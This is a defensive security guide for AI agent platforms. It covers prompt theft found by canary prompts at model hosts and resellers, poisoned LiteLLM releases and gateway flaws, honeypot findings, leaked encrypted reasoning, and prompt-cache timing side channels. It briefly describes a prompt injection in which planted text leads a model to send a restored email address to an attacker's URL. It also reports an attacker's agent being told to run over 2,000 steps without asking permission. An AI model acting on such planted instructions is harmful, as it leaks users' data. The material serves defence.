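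The test is much weaker against a router that substitutes another model on only some requests. If the fraction substituted is *q*, MMD² is multiplied by *q*². At 10% substitution, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper by Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, evaluated several auditing methods and found those that rely on text alone unreliable against quantised models and random substitution. Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, gave stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return them. A router might also detect test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Audits should therefore use prompts that resemble production traffic, sent from the production account and spread over weeks.

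A pass shows that the responses look right. It says nothing about who ran the model or who kept the prompt.

### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, led the company's test of where prompts go, the largest so far. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported three breaches at model hosts, theft of prompts, and zero data retention (ZDR) settings that companies had ignored.

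Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web link, a fake login and a working AWS key for an empty account. Dragos logged every attempt to use them and, because each secret appeared in only one request, could trace the attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

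Dragos also mapped the routes. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that requests included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the request. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped the next hop's error message inside its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

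#### Break-ins at three hosts

Attackers stole data from at least three companies that host models. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request sent in those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the host had rejected before running a model, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. But stealing a complete request log kept at that point would produce the same pattern. A ZDR setting might have kept a prompt out of such a log, but it could not have stopped someone from copying live traffic.

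In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests did carry a ZDR flag. Attackers tried some keys within hours. They made tens of thousands of AWS calls, searching the accounts for stored files and more passwords, trying to switch on AWS's hosted models, and adding their own users to keep their access. Secrets from two of the hosts turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker broke into both.

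Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the hosts processed the test prompts alongside real customers' requests, and the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

#### Resellers who logged prompts

In the second finding, sellers on an open marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, switched on ordinary request logging and kept the data that came through, without breaking into anything. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Dragos identified them by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to misuse. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a Dragos server as its administrator.

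Platforms could end up using the marketplace without choosing to. Dragos found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

#### Links fetched despite ZDR

The third finding concerned a Chinese AI developer that Dragos did not name at first. According to KBY Technologies, over half of the prompts that Dragos submitted to this developer's models from July to October led to someone opening the planted link. Among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The fetches typically came two to three days after the prompt, from an internet connection in Singapore. They occurred only when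 a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models. This comparison is the best evidence that the links leaked at MiniMax, since the model was the same and only the operator differed.

One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app, 24 days after Dragos sent it. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

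MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages arriving through other providers and had automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it did not keep full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. This explanation fits the Singapore fetches, and a stored list of links could also explain the fetch on Feishu, even if nobody kept the whole prompt. But by this account, MiniMax still stored parts of prompts whose senders had asked for no storage. MiniMax did not address the Feishu chat or the attempts to download private code repositories named in the prompts. Dragos noticed those attempts after the link fetching appeared to stop on 22 October, and it's not clear who made them or whether they obtained any code.

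The experiment shows that several routes leaked and that ZDR flags did not reliably prevent leaks. It does not give a leak rate for the industry. *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt*, a German summary, rightly notes that the experiment does not prove that all providers expose conversations.

### What the hosts said went wrong

OpenRouter said on 22 November that it had removed three providers, found no breach of its own systems and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints until they pass validation, in some cases as a precaution. It plans to use Dragos's method permanently.

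Reports disagree on whether OpenRouter named the three providers it removed. KBY Technologies said on the day of the announcement that it had not. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes disclosures by Together AI, Phala and Novita but does not connect them with the removals. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies those three as the removed providers, citing OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, dated 24 November, also identifies them and relies on BleepingComputer. Together AI, Phala and Novita were very probably the providers removed, although the two reports that identify them are not independent.

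The companies gave different explanations, and Atlas Cloud, a fourth host, withdrew its models from OpenRouter voluntarily.

| Company | What it said happened | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some requests from June and July to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
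| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that processed requests, and obtained application credentials from virtual machines | Requests from OpenRouter to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API | Some MiniMax requests from 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | It forwarded requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore, where the links may have been exposed | Requests to MiniMax M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |

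Dragos's post did not name the three hosts it found compromised, so they may not be the providers that were removed. Phala's dates match those of the largest theft, and Together AI's stolen samples come from around the time of the earliest one. Novita, however, described a mistake, not a break-in. If its account is complete, at least one compromised host is still unidentified.

Novita's routing error shows that even a platform that chooses its providers carefully may not control where its requests go. OpenRouter's *Providers* page at one time listed Novita as an American company with "No training" and "ZDR" labels. It listed MiniMax separately, in Singapore, without the ZDR label. A platform that selected Novita and required ZDR would have excluded MiniMax, but the error could still have sent some of its requests there. A test for model substitution would probably not have caught this, because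 MiniMax was serving its own genuine model.

The platform might not have had a claim against the router either. ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for Third-Party AI Provider Data Handling* records a clause in OpenRouter's privacy policy in which the company disclaims control of, and responsibility for, how model providers handle customers' prompts and responses.

### What a canary can and cannot prove

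If someone uses a long random key that the platform placed in only one prompt, that person or program has obtained the prompt, or at least the key, because guessing it is not realistic. However, the platform's own logs, debugging tools and list of canaries may also hold copies of the key, so the leak may have come from the platform itself. The platform can help detect such a leak by storing extra canaries in the same list and never sending them. If someone uses one of those, the leak is inside the platform.

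To find out which company on the route leaked the data, the platform has to send matching requests by different routes, each with its own canary, as Dragos did with the resellers. A single hit is not enough. A hit also does not show who was responsible, because the address in the log may belong to a rented server and the company that lost the data may itself be a victim. For instance, Dragos detected unusual activity from the Moscow region involving MiniMax links but could not establish that anyone had opened them from Russia.

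An unused canary is much weaker evidence, because someone can store a prompt, read it or train a model on it without touching the canary, and a careful thief may recognise a test key and leave it alone. If nobody uses any of *n* canaries, the platform can be 95% confident that the true rate of use is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 canaries. But this covers only secrets used while the platform is watching, and it assumes that thefts are independent, whereas the largest Dragos theft was concentrated in a few short periods. A platform that sends one canary a day at a random time has only about a 4% chance of sending it during a particular one-hour period, so frequent canaries spread over the day are better than a large batch once a quarter.

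### A procedure for a platform

Moore recommends running models on the platform's own machines where possible, and otherwise buying directly from a major provider. Buying directly removes the router and any resellers behind it. The provider and its subcontractors remain in the route, but the platform has a contract with the provider and can audit its terms. A platform that uses a router mainly for backup can often sign up with two providers and switch between them in its own harness. For open-weight models, the platform should ask for written confirmation that the host runs the model itself and does not forward requests to the developer.

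If the platform still needs a router, it should pin the upstream providers by listing the ones it accepts and turning off automatic fallback to others. It should also avoid resellers that offer steep discounts. Pinning controls which host the router chooses, but not what that host does with the request. Moore writes that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Pinning also doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same, since a host can change its software or settings without changing the model's name.

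The platform should next send canaries along every route that production traffic uses, including the backups. Each request should carry a fresh link and a fresh key for an empty, fully logged account. Thinkst, a security company, offers such tokens free. The platform should send some requests with the ZDR setting and some without, and compare the results. The requests should be artificial and have no tools attached, because an agent that finds a key or link in its prompt may try it and set off the alert itself. They should otherwise look like ordinary traffic, and test sessions should be long enough to trigger changes that begin only after dozens of requests. The platform has to keep monitoring for months, because some of Dragos's links were opened months after a single request.

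Different signals call for different responses.

| Signal | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A system fetches an image link within seconds | Ordinary processing of the request | Check that the address belongs to a company the platform approved |
| A program fetches a link days later | Someone stored at least the link | Compare requests with and without ZDR, and ask each company on the route about link scanning |
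| Several people's devices open a link | Someone has shared stored data | Stop using the route for customer data, and ask the provider who had access |
| Someone tries a planted key or password | Someone obtained the secret and acted on it | Treat it as a breach |
| Someone uses a canary that the platform never sent | The platform's own systems leaked | Investigate the platform before accusing a provider |

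The platform should treat a hit as a breach and assume that whoever took the canary also took real prompts from the same route. It should stop using the route, replace every real credential sent over it since the last date the platform can trust, and determine which customers it must notify. When reporting the hit to the provider, it should reveal only part of the canary, as Dragos did. If someone later uses the complete secret, the platform will know that they did not learn it from the report.

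## Protecting the platform's own gateway, keys and logs

A platform can avoid outside routers by running its own gateway, but the gateway still reads every request in plain text. It also attaches the provider's key to each request and often logs the exchange. One process therefore holds the keys for every provider and has access to every customer's traffic.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that a gateway may have permissions in the platform's cloud account and connections to internal tools. Encrypting the stored keys protects them less than it seems to. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* points out that the gateway has to use the keys, so the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine.

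LiteLLM, an open-source gateway and Python library, is the best-documented case. In 2026 attackers put malware into its releases twice, and researchers reported a series of flaws in its code. This record is partly due to its popularity, which attracts both attackers and researchers, so a rival with fewer published flaws is not necessarily safer.

### Two poisoned releases

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. The malware searched each infected machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

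The attack began at Aqua, which makes Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. After disclosing a breach on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua believes the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. On 19 March, the attackers made Trivy's release tags point to a malicious version. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and the malicious scanner stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI.

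The malware did not affect platforms running LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with fixed versions of its components. Some platforms that had never chosen LiteLLM could still have received the malware, because agent frameworks may install LiteLLM automatically. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The domain count doesn't show how many of the stolen keys anyone used.

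Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second attack, on 21 October, to a master key that LiteLLM committed to a public repository in May. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, as Martin (2026) explains in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. On 10 October, 136 days after the commit, an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running agents.

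The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the tool held a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave access to every repository. The attacker then used it to steal tokens from two more engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules that week so that any two engineers could publish a version. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

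The malicious version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, although download counts can include repeated downloads by automated builds. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access.

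The official Docker image gave no protection this time, because the attacker had poisoned it too. Checking signatures would not have helped either, since LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline signed the release. Installing only versions at least a day old would have avoided both attacks, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

### Flaws in the gateway

The flaw CVE-2026-84377 let any authenticated user make LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address the user chose. On an agent platform, authenticated users may include every customer with a gateway key, and anyone who has stolen one. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. That seems low for a gateway operator, who could lose every provider key at once.

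The fix reached PyPI on 9 August, but the Python community's advisory database did not list the flaw until 1 October, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. A platform whose scanner relied on that database would have learned of the flaw 53 days after the fix was released. The same article warns that one suggested workaround, refusing connection settings supplied by users, is already the default and doesn't remove the flaw.

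CVE-2026-40217 was a flaw in a LiteLLM safety feature that lets administrators write their own Python code to check traffic. LiteLLM ran test code in a sandbox that the code could escape. The code could then take over the gateway process, which has full system privileges in the default Docker image. In default configurations, an attacker needed an administrator's credential, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026). However, Obsidian Security found other flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

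*Proof Over Prediction*, from the security company Zenity, dates the flaw's public disclosure to 10 April. Zenity recorded the first attempts to exploit it within five days. LiteLLM released version 1.83.9 on 17 April, so the fix, in version 1.83.11, almost certainly came after those first attempts. Installing the fix promptly would not have been enough, and a platform would have needed to block the feature or keep its gateway off the public internet.

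The table gives fixed versions from the OSV records, LiteLLM's security notices and, for the full list of CVE-2026-84377 fixes, its advisory.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | Bypass login if the operator had enabled an optional login method | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Insert database commands through the API key check | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Run code in the gateway process | 1.83.11; 1.83.14-stable also fixes the related flaws |
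| CVE-2026-48710 | Reach management functions without logging in, under certain conditions | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Redirect provider keys | 1.88.6, 1.89.7, 1.90.7, 1.91.5, 1.92.2, 1.93.2, 1.94.3, 1.95.1 and 1.96.2 |

A reasonable update policy is to hold routine releases for a day or two and to install security fixes sooner, after confirming through more than one channel that the release is genuine. Keeping the gateway on a private network makes the delay less dangerous. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations privately before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch. Other users will wait longer for the fix, but attackers should know less about the flaw in the meantime.

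### What honeypots recorded

Honeypots are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. Zenity ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI servers on several clouds and reported nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Zenity Labs, its research arm, separately counted requests made between 22 February and 3 June 2026 that only gathered information.

| Activity on Zenity's decoys | Requests | Source addresses |
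|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a server responds, and its version | About 60,000 | 235 |
| Reading the list of available models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |
| Asking the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 |
| Trying to exploit CVE-2026-40217, in the six weeks after disclosure | Nearly 600 | 8 |
| Trying to steal keys through LiteLLM's connection test | Almost 3,000 | More than 20 |

A few automated scanners account for much of this traffic. One address sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings while trying 40 different API keys, including a common default. Together they made about 44,000 requests, so total requests are a poor measure of the number of attackers.

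Wiz ran its own honeypots for 90 days and described attackers' methods but gave no totals. Some intruders read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. Keeping the key out of configuration files would not have stopped them, though it is still sensible. Others installed cryptocurrency miners on the server.

Attackers also used Zenity's decoys to run their own agents. One directed an automated hacking agent at a French online shop and instructed it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Another group used a decoy as a backup model service after running out of paid credit. A platform with an open gateway could therefore be billed for someone else's agents and appear to be the source of their attacks.

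Both companies sell security products, and a decoy may be easier to enter than a well-run gateway. Their results show that attackers look for these systems and know how they work, but the results don't show how often attackers break into real ones.

### Logs as a second copy of the data

Gateway logs can contain everything the provider receives. If the platform logs a prompt, staff, intruders and courts may be able to obtain it from the platform's systems, even if the provider deletes its own copy immediately under zero data retention (ZDR).

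Agent traffic makes this worse. In the earlier example of a 30-call run, a gateway that logged every request in full would store 27 copies of the database password. Logging only the new messages from each call would save space and leave fewer copies to find and delete.

A leak at 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that resells access to many models, shows how much such logs can reveal. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that anyone could open one of the company's Azure storage containers, which held 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes). The files included over 144,000 chat logs with prompts and replies, some containing home addresses and dates of birth. Researchers also found conversations from the customer-support chatbot of a manufacturer that used 302.ai, whose own customers may never have heard of the service.

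The researchers found the data on 2 August 2026, notified 302.ai on 11 August and saw on 8 September that the container was closed. They found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, but the data may have stayed open for up to four weeks after the warning. No provider's retention setting would have protected this copy.

Monitoring software can also record credentials by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway could log a request's authorisation headers, which contained API keys in plain text, when a custom guardrail (a check that runs on traffic) returned the whole request. The keys could appear in spending logs and in the platform's tracing system, where anyone with access could see them.

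Jensen and Wang's later analysis attributed the October theft of GitHub tokens to the unrevoked master key, although LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken them from its gateway's logs. Logging responses is still a hazard, because LiteLLM had seen cases in which the coding agent Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into a response, and a gateway that logs responses could store the token.

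### Secrets in encrypted reasoning

Agent logs also contain encrypted reasoning that the platform cannot read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide what a model writes while working towards an answer, partly to stop competitors from training on it. They send it to the harness in encrypted blocks, which the harness passes back in later calls so that the providers don't have to store them. The encryption also lets the provider detect any changes to a block.

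In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that this encryption did not keep the reasoning secret. The researchers decoded blocks from all three providers using ordinary API access. They collected 315,320 blocks from public repositories, where developers had shared session logs, and recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. Real users' sessions contained 62 of the API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

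That is about one credential per 1,700 blocks, but one session can contain many blocks. Some developers had removed sensitive details from the readable text without knowing that the blocks held copies. The researchers could not compare their results with the original reasoning, but in separate tests the length of the decoded text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported.

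The team disclosed the problem to the providers and proposed changes to how they encrypt and accept the blocks. Existing protections were uneven. In July 2026, other Claude models could not process blocks from Anthropic's Fable 5, but blocks from the other Claude models had no such restriction. In February, LiteLLM had found that OpenAI's API rejected encrypted items created by a different organisation, yet Panfilov and colleagues describe blocks as interchangeable between users. A platform should therefore ask each provider to confirm in writing that it accepts a block only from the account that received it.

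Until then, the platform should treat the blocks as readable customer data. It can keep them while a session is active and delete them afterwards, but it then cannot resume the session with its original reasoning. It should also remove them from any log it shares, and replace credentials that appeared in sessions it has already published.

### Limiting the damage from stolen keys

Gateways usually issue their own keys to customers without exposing the provider keys. Giving each customer a separate gateway key is easy and lets the platform trace misuse and cut off one customer without interrupting the others. Separate provider keys limit what someone can do with a stolen one, but they take more work to create, monitor and replace.

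Spending caps make that separation more useful. Suppose 200 customers each spend $50 a day on model calls. A shared provider key needs a daily cap above $10,000, and a thief could spend all of it. With separate provider keys capped at $100 a day, one stolen key can cost at most $100 a day. But an intruder in the gateway could steal all 200 keys and spend $20,000 a day, so the platform also needs an overall cap. Tight caps will sometimes stop an honest customer's agent mid-task. They also do little for confidentiality, because a thief may be able to spend almost nothing while using a key to download files stored with the provider.

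Some platforms go further and give each customer a separate account with the provider. This can cause requests that carry encrypted reasoning to fail. In LiteLLM's February incident, the gateway spread one session's requests over several accounts, and follow-up requests failed because OpenAI rejected reasoning blocks from another organisation. The gateway therefore has to keep each session on one account, which makes it harder to switch when that account reaches a limit or fails.

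Short-lived credentials make stolen data less useful to an attacker. If the stolen AWS credentials had expired after an hour, they would have been useless by the time the October attacker began testing them. A 90-day limit would have disabled LiteLLM's forgotten master key before anyone used it. The platform needs reliable credential renewal, because agents will stop if renewal fails. Short lifetimes don't help much while an intruder controls the gateway, since the gateway can keep requesting new credentials.

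The platform should also restrict the gateway to a short allowlist of addresses, since the gateway needs to reach only its providers and a few internal services. This would block most attempts to send keys to an attacker's server, including those that exploit CVE-2026-84377. Operators have to update the list whenever the platform adds a provider.

### Deciding what to log and for how long

Logging only an approved list of fields is safer than logging everything and then trying to remove secrets, because redaction software detects keys with a familiar format but can miss a password in an ordinary sentence. The approved fields might include the customer, time, model, provider, token counts and names of the tools called. Some failures will be harder to reproduce without the full text, so the operator may want to keep it for a small sample of sessions or when a customer agrees.

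A platform can delete content and metadata on different schedules, for example keeping content for a week and metadata for a year. If a canary revealed a leak months later, investigators could still use the metadata to see which customers' requests used a particular route, but they would no longer have the prompts. Both schedules have to cover backups, debugging exports and outside monitoring services.

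### Recognising a stolen key

Several signs suggest that someone else is using a key or has entered the gateway:

- The provider's dashboard shows use from unfamiliar internet addresses, which SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* recommends monitoring.
- The provider bills for more calls than the gateway has logged.
- A customer's key starts listing models or sending one-word greetings to each of them.
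- The gateway contacts a server that nobody configured, or starts a command shell.
- An unfamiliar user account appears in the gateway.
- Someone uses a fake provider key that the platform stored beside the real ones as a canary.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A new office or cloud region changes the source address, and a developer testing a connection may well send "hi". Retries can also make the bill differ from the log. Use of the planted key is much stronger evidence, since no legitimate software should use it.

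Once the platform has good evidence that a key was stolen, it should revoke the key before investigating how the thief got it. Deleting the file that exposed the key is not enough, as LiteLLM's October attack showed. If the intruder may have entered the gateway, the platform should revoke every credential there at the same time and create replacements on a clean machine, though this will probably interrupt customers' work. Replacing the credentials one by one would keep the service running, but an intruder with one working token could steal the new ones, as in Aqua's case.

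## Reducing what providers and observers can learn

Data terms, route tests and a secure gateway limit what happens to customer data after it leaves the platform. The platform can also send less data, or send it to machines whose operators cannot read it. The table lists the options roughly from least to most expensive, except for the two measures against side channels, which are leaks through timing or size instead of content. These measures cost less than redaction but close smaller leaks.

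| Measure | Leak it closes | What still gets out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Keys and passwords in prompts and logs | The rest of the prompt | A service to build and secure |
| Redaction | Names, account numbers and other identifiers | Whatever the filter misses | Tuning, and some lost task quality |
| Separate prompt caches | One customer detecting what another sent | The prompt itself, to the provider | A slightly higher bill |
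| Unstreamed responses | Much of the detail in encrypted traffic | Total length and timing | A longer wait for the first words |
| Attested router | Prompts and tool calls, to the router's operator | The prompt, to the provider | Verification work and a few milliseconds per call |
| Enclave-hosted model | Prompts, to the company running the model | Sizes and timing | Fewer models to choose from |
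| Self-hosted model | Prompts, to any outside model company | Whatever the platform's own systems leak | Hardware, staff and a weaker model |

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

An agent that works with GitHub needs an access token, but the model never has to see it. A credential broker stores the real token and adds it to a request after the model has written the tool call. It works in six steps:

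1. An administrator stores the token in the broker, with the address it may go to and the place in the request where it belongs.
2. The harness tells the model only that a connection with a certain name exists.
3. The model returns a tool call with that name, or with a placeholder where the token would go.
4. The harness passes the request to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox.
5. The broker checks the destination against the stored address, swaps the placeholder for the real token and sends the request.
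6. The broker removes any copy of the token from the reply before returning it, since some services repeat request headers in their error messages.

The token never enters the history, so the provider, the router and the gateway's logs never receive it. This doesn't protect secrets that the agent finds itself. In the earlier 30-call example, the database password came from a customer's configuration file, so a broker would have kept it out of the prompts only if someone had first replaced it in the file with a placeholder.

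In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the product's sandbox that called GitHub through the broker and received an authenticated reply, although the code held no token. They looked for the token in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the request headers that the code had prepared, and didn't find it. They also sent requests to three public services that echo whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the token. OpenAI's API, which the connection didn't cover, rejected their request as unauthenticated.

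All 16 security probes passed. Another connection, to a Federal Reserve data service, failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service required it in the URL. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't complete its task.

The product's own maker ran sixteen probes, which show that the design can work but not that it withstands a determined attacker. The team did not test redirects or a destination controlled by an attacker, either of which could expose a token that the broker had correctly attached. An agent can also misuse a token it cannot see. On the researchers' own 25-point scale, the broker reduced the risk of secrets being pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but reduced the risk of connections having too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

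### Redacting personal data

Redaction software has to find personal data and then remove or replace it. Pattern matching finds text with a fixed format, such as email addresses, card numbers and keys with a known prefix. It is fast and its matches are predictable, but it cannot recognise a person's name.

Entity recognition uses a small model on the platform's own machines to label names, places and organisations from their context. It can label "Jordan" as a customer in one sentence and a country in another. It is slower than pattern matching, and its mistakes are harder to predict, especially with rare names, other languages and text that isn't in sentences, such as logs and spreadsheets. Most platforms will need both methods.

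If a redaction filter catches 95% of names and an agent opens a file containing 40, two names get through on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. The harness then resends the missed names with every later call. Redaction therefore reduces the personal data a provider holds, but, as with the de-identified ChatGPT logs, it rarely makes a long session anonymous.

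A filter's miss rate on news articles or medical notes is a poor guide to its miss rate on source code or support tickets, so the platform has to measure the rate on its own traffic. One way is to plant 300 made-up identifiers in copies of real traffic. If the filter catches all 300, the 3/<i>n</i> rule used earlier for canaries gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for similar items.

After finding an identifier, the software can delete it or replace it with a reversible placeholder. For example, "Maria Lopez" becomes "PERSON_1" throughout the session, and the platform keeps the table that links them. The model can still connect a complaint and a payment made by the same person, which it could not do if every name became "[removed]". The harness puts the real name back into the final answer.

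Redaction is harder with agents because the model's output goes to tools as well as to people. If the model generates a call to send an email to "EMAIL_3", the harness has to restore the real address before running the tool, and then redact the tool's output. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that causes the model to request a URL on the attacker's server containing "EMAIL_3". A harness that restores every placeholder would then send the real email address to the attacker. The harness should therefore restore values only in fields that need them, such as the recipient field of an approved email tool.

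Rewriting text can also break a task. A filter may mistake a software version number for an IP address, or replace a date of birth that the model needs to calculate someone's age. Xie and colleagues discuss Portcullis, a proxy that masks sensitive fields and restores them in the response, but their own router passes text through unchanged because rewriting can alter the meaning of tool calls. A platform can measure the loss by running the same tasks with and without redaction. It can often reduce the loss by replacing a value with a less precise one, such as an age range for a date of birth.

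The best place for the filter is where new text enters the history, including tool results. If the harness stores only the redacted version, it doesn't have to scan the whole conversation before every call, and the placeholders stay the same between calls, which keeps the provider's discount for repeated text. Redacting before sending also keeps personal data out of the encrypted reasoning blocks, where Panfilov and colleagues found details that developers had removed from the readable text of their logs.

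### What a shared prompt cache reveals

As a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In the models that agents use, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whatever text follows. Providers store them in a key-value cache and reuse them when a new request starts with the same text. This shortens the time to first token, the wait before the response begins.

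If unrelated customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at how someone else's prompt begins and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone has recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and timed it. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for completely new prompts. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising by luck.

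Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. At two of the seven, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

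Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess invalidates every later one. Each attempt also adds the attacker's guess to the cache, so repeating the measurement can't show whether it was already there.

Confirming a good guess is much easier. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, the pseudonymous blogger obormot (2026) ran vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, on a rented graphics processor. One simulated customer repeatedly sent a 619-token system prompt, and another tried five candidates of about the same length, once each. The correct candidate took 76 milliseconds and the other four took 133–136. The server was lightly loaded, and a busy commercial service would give noisier times. Still, someone with a leaked contract could plausibly use this method to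 check whether a competitor's agent had just read it.

#### How routers bring sharing back

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November and December 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when he called them directly. But when he used OpenRouter's default settings, prompts from one OpenRouter account produced cache hits for another. OpenRouter was using its own provider account for everyone, so the providers treated all its customers as one organisation.

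Response times clearly showed cache sharing on Fireworks but not on Groq, where the cached-token count in the response showed a hit every time. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit, far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for this kind of evidence. But the prompts were random, so even those few hits are hard to explain without some sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter.

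An agent platform that serves all its customers through one provider account has the same weakness. How to fix it depends on the provider:

- Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that caches are separate for each organisation. They are also separate for each workspace on Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, but not on Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service.
- OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* limits sharing to one organisation. The company's current guide adds that giving each customer a separate cache key helps prevent customers from probing one another's prompts.
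- Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that Azure does not share caches between subscriptions.

In 2025, Fahey regarded OpenAI's cache key as a hint about which server to use, not a firm boundary. OpenAI now describes the key as preventing groups of requests from reusing each other's cache. That is a stronger claim, but a platform should still test it with two accounts of its own. The platform should also avoid passing cached-token counts on to customers, because on Groq those counts revealed more than timing did.

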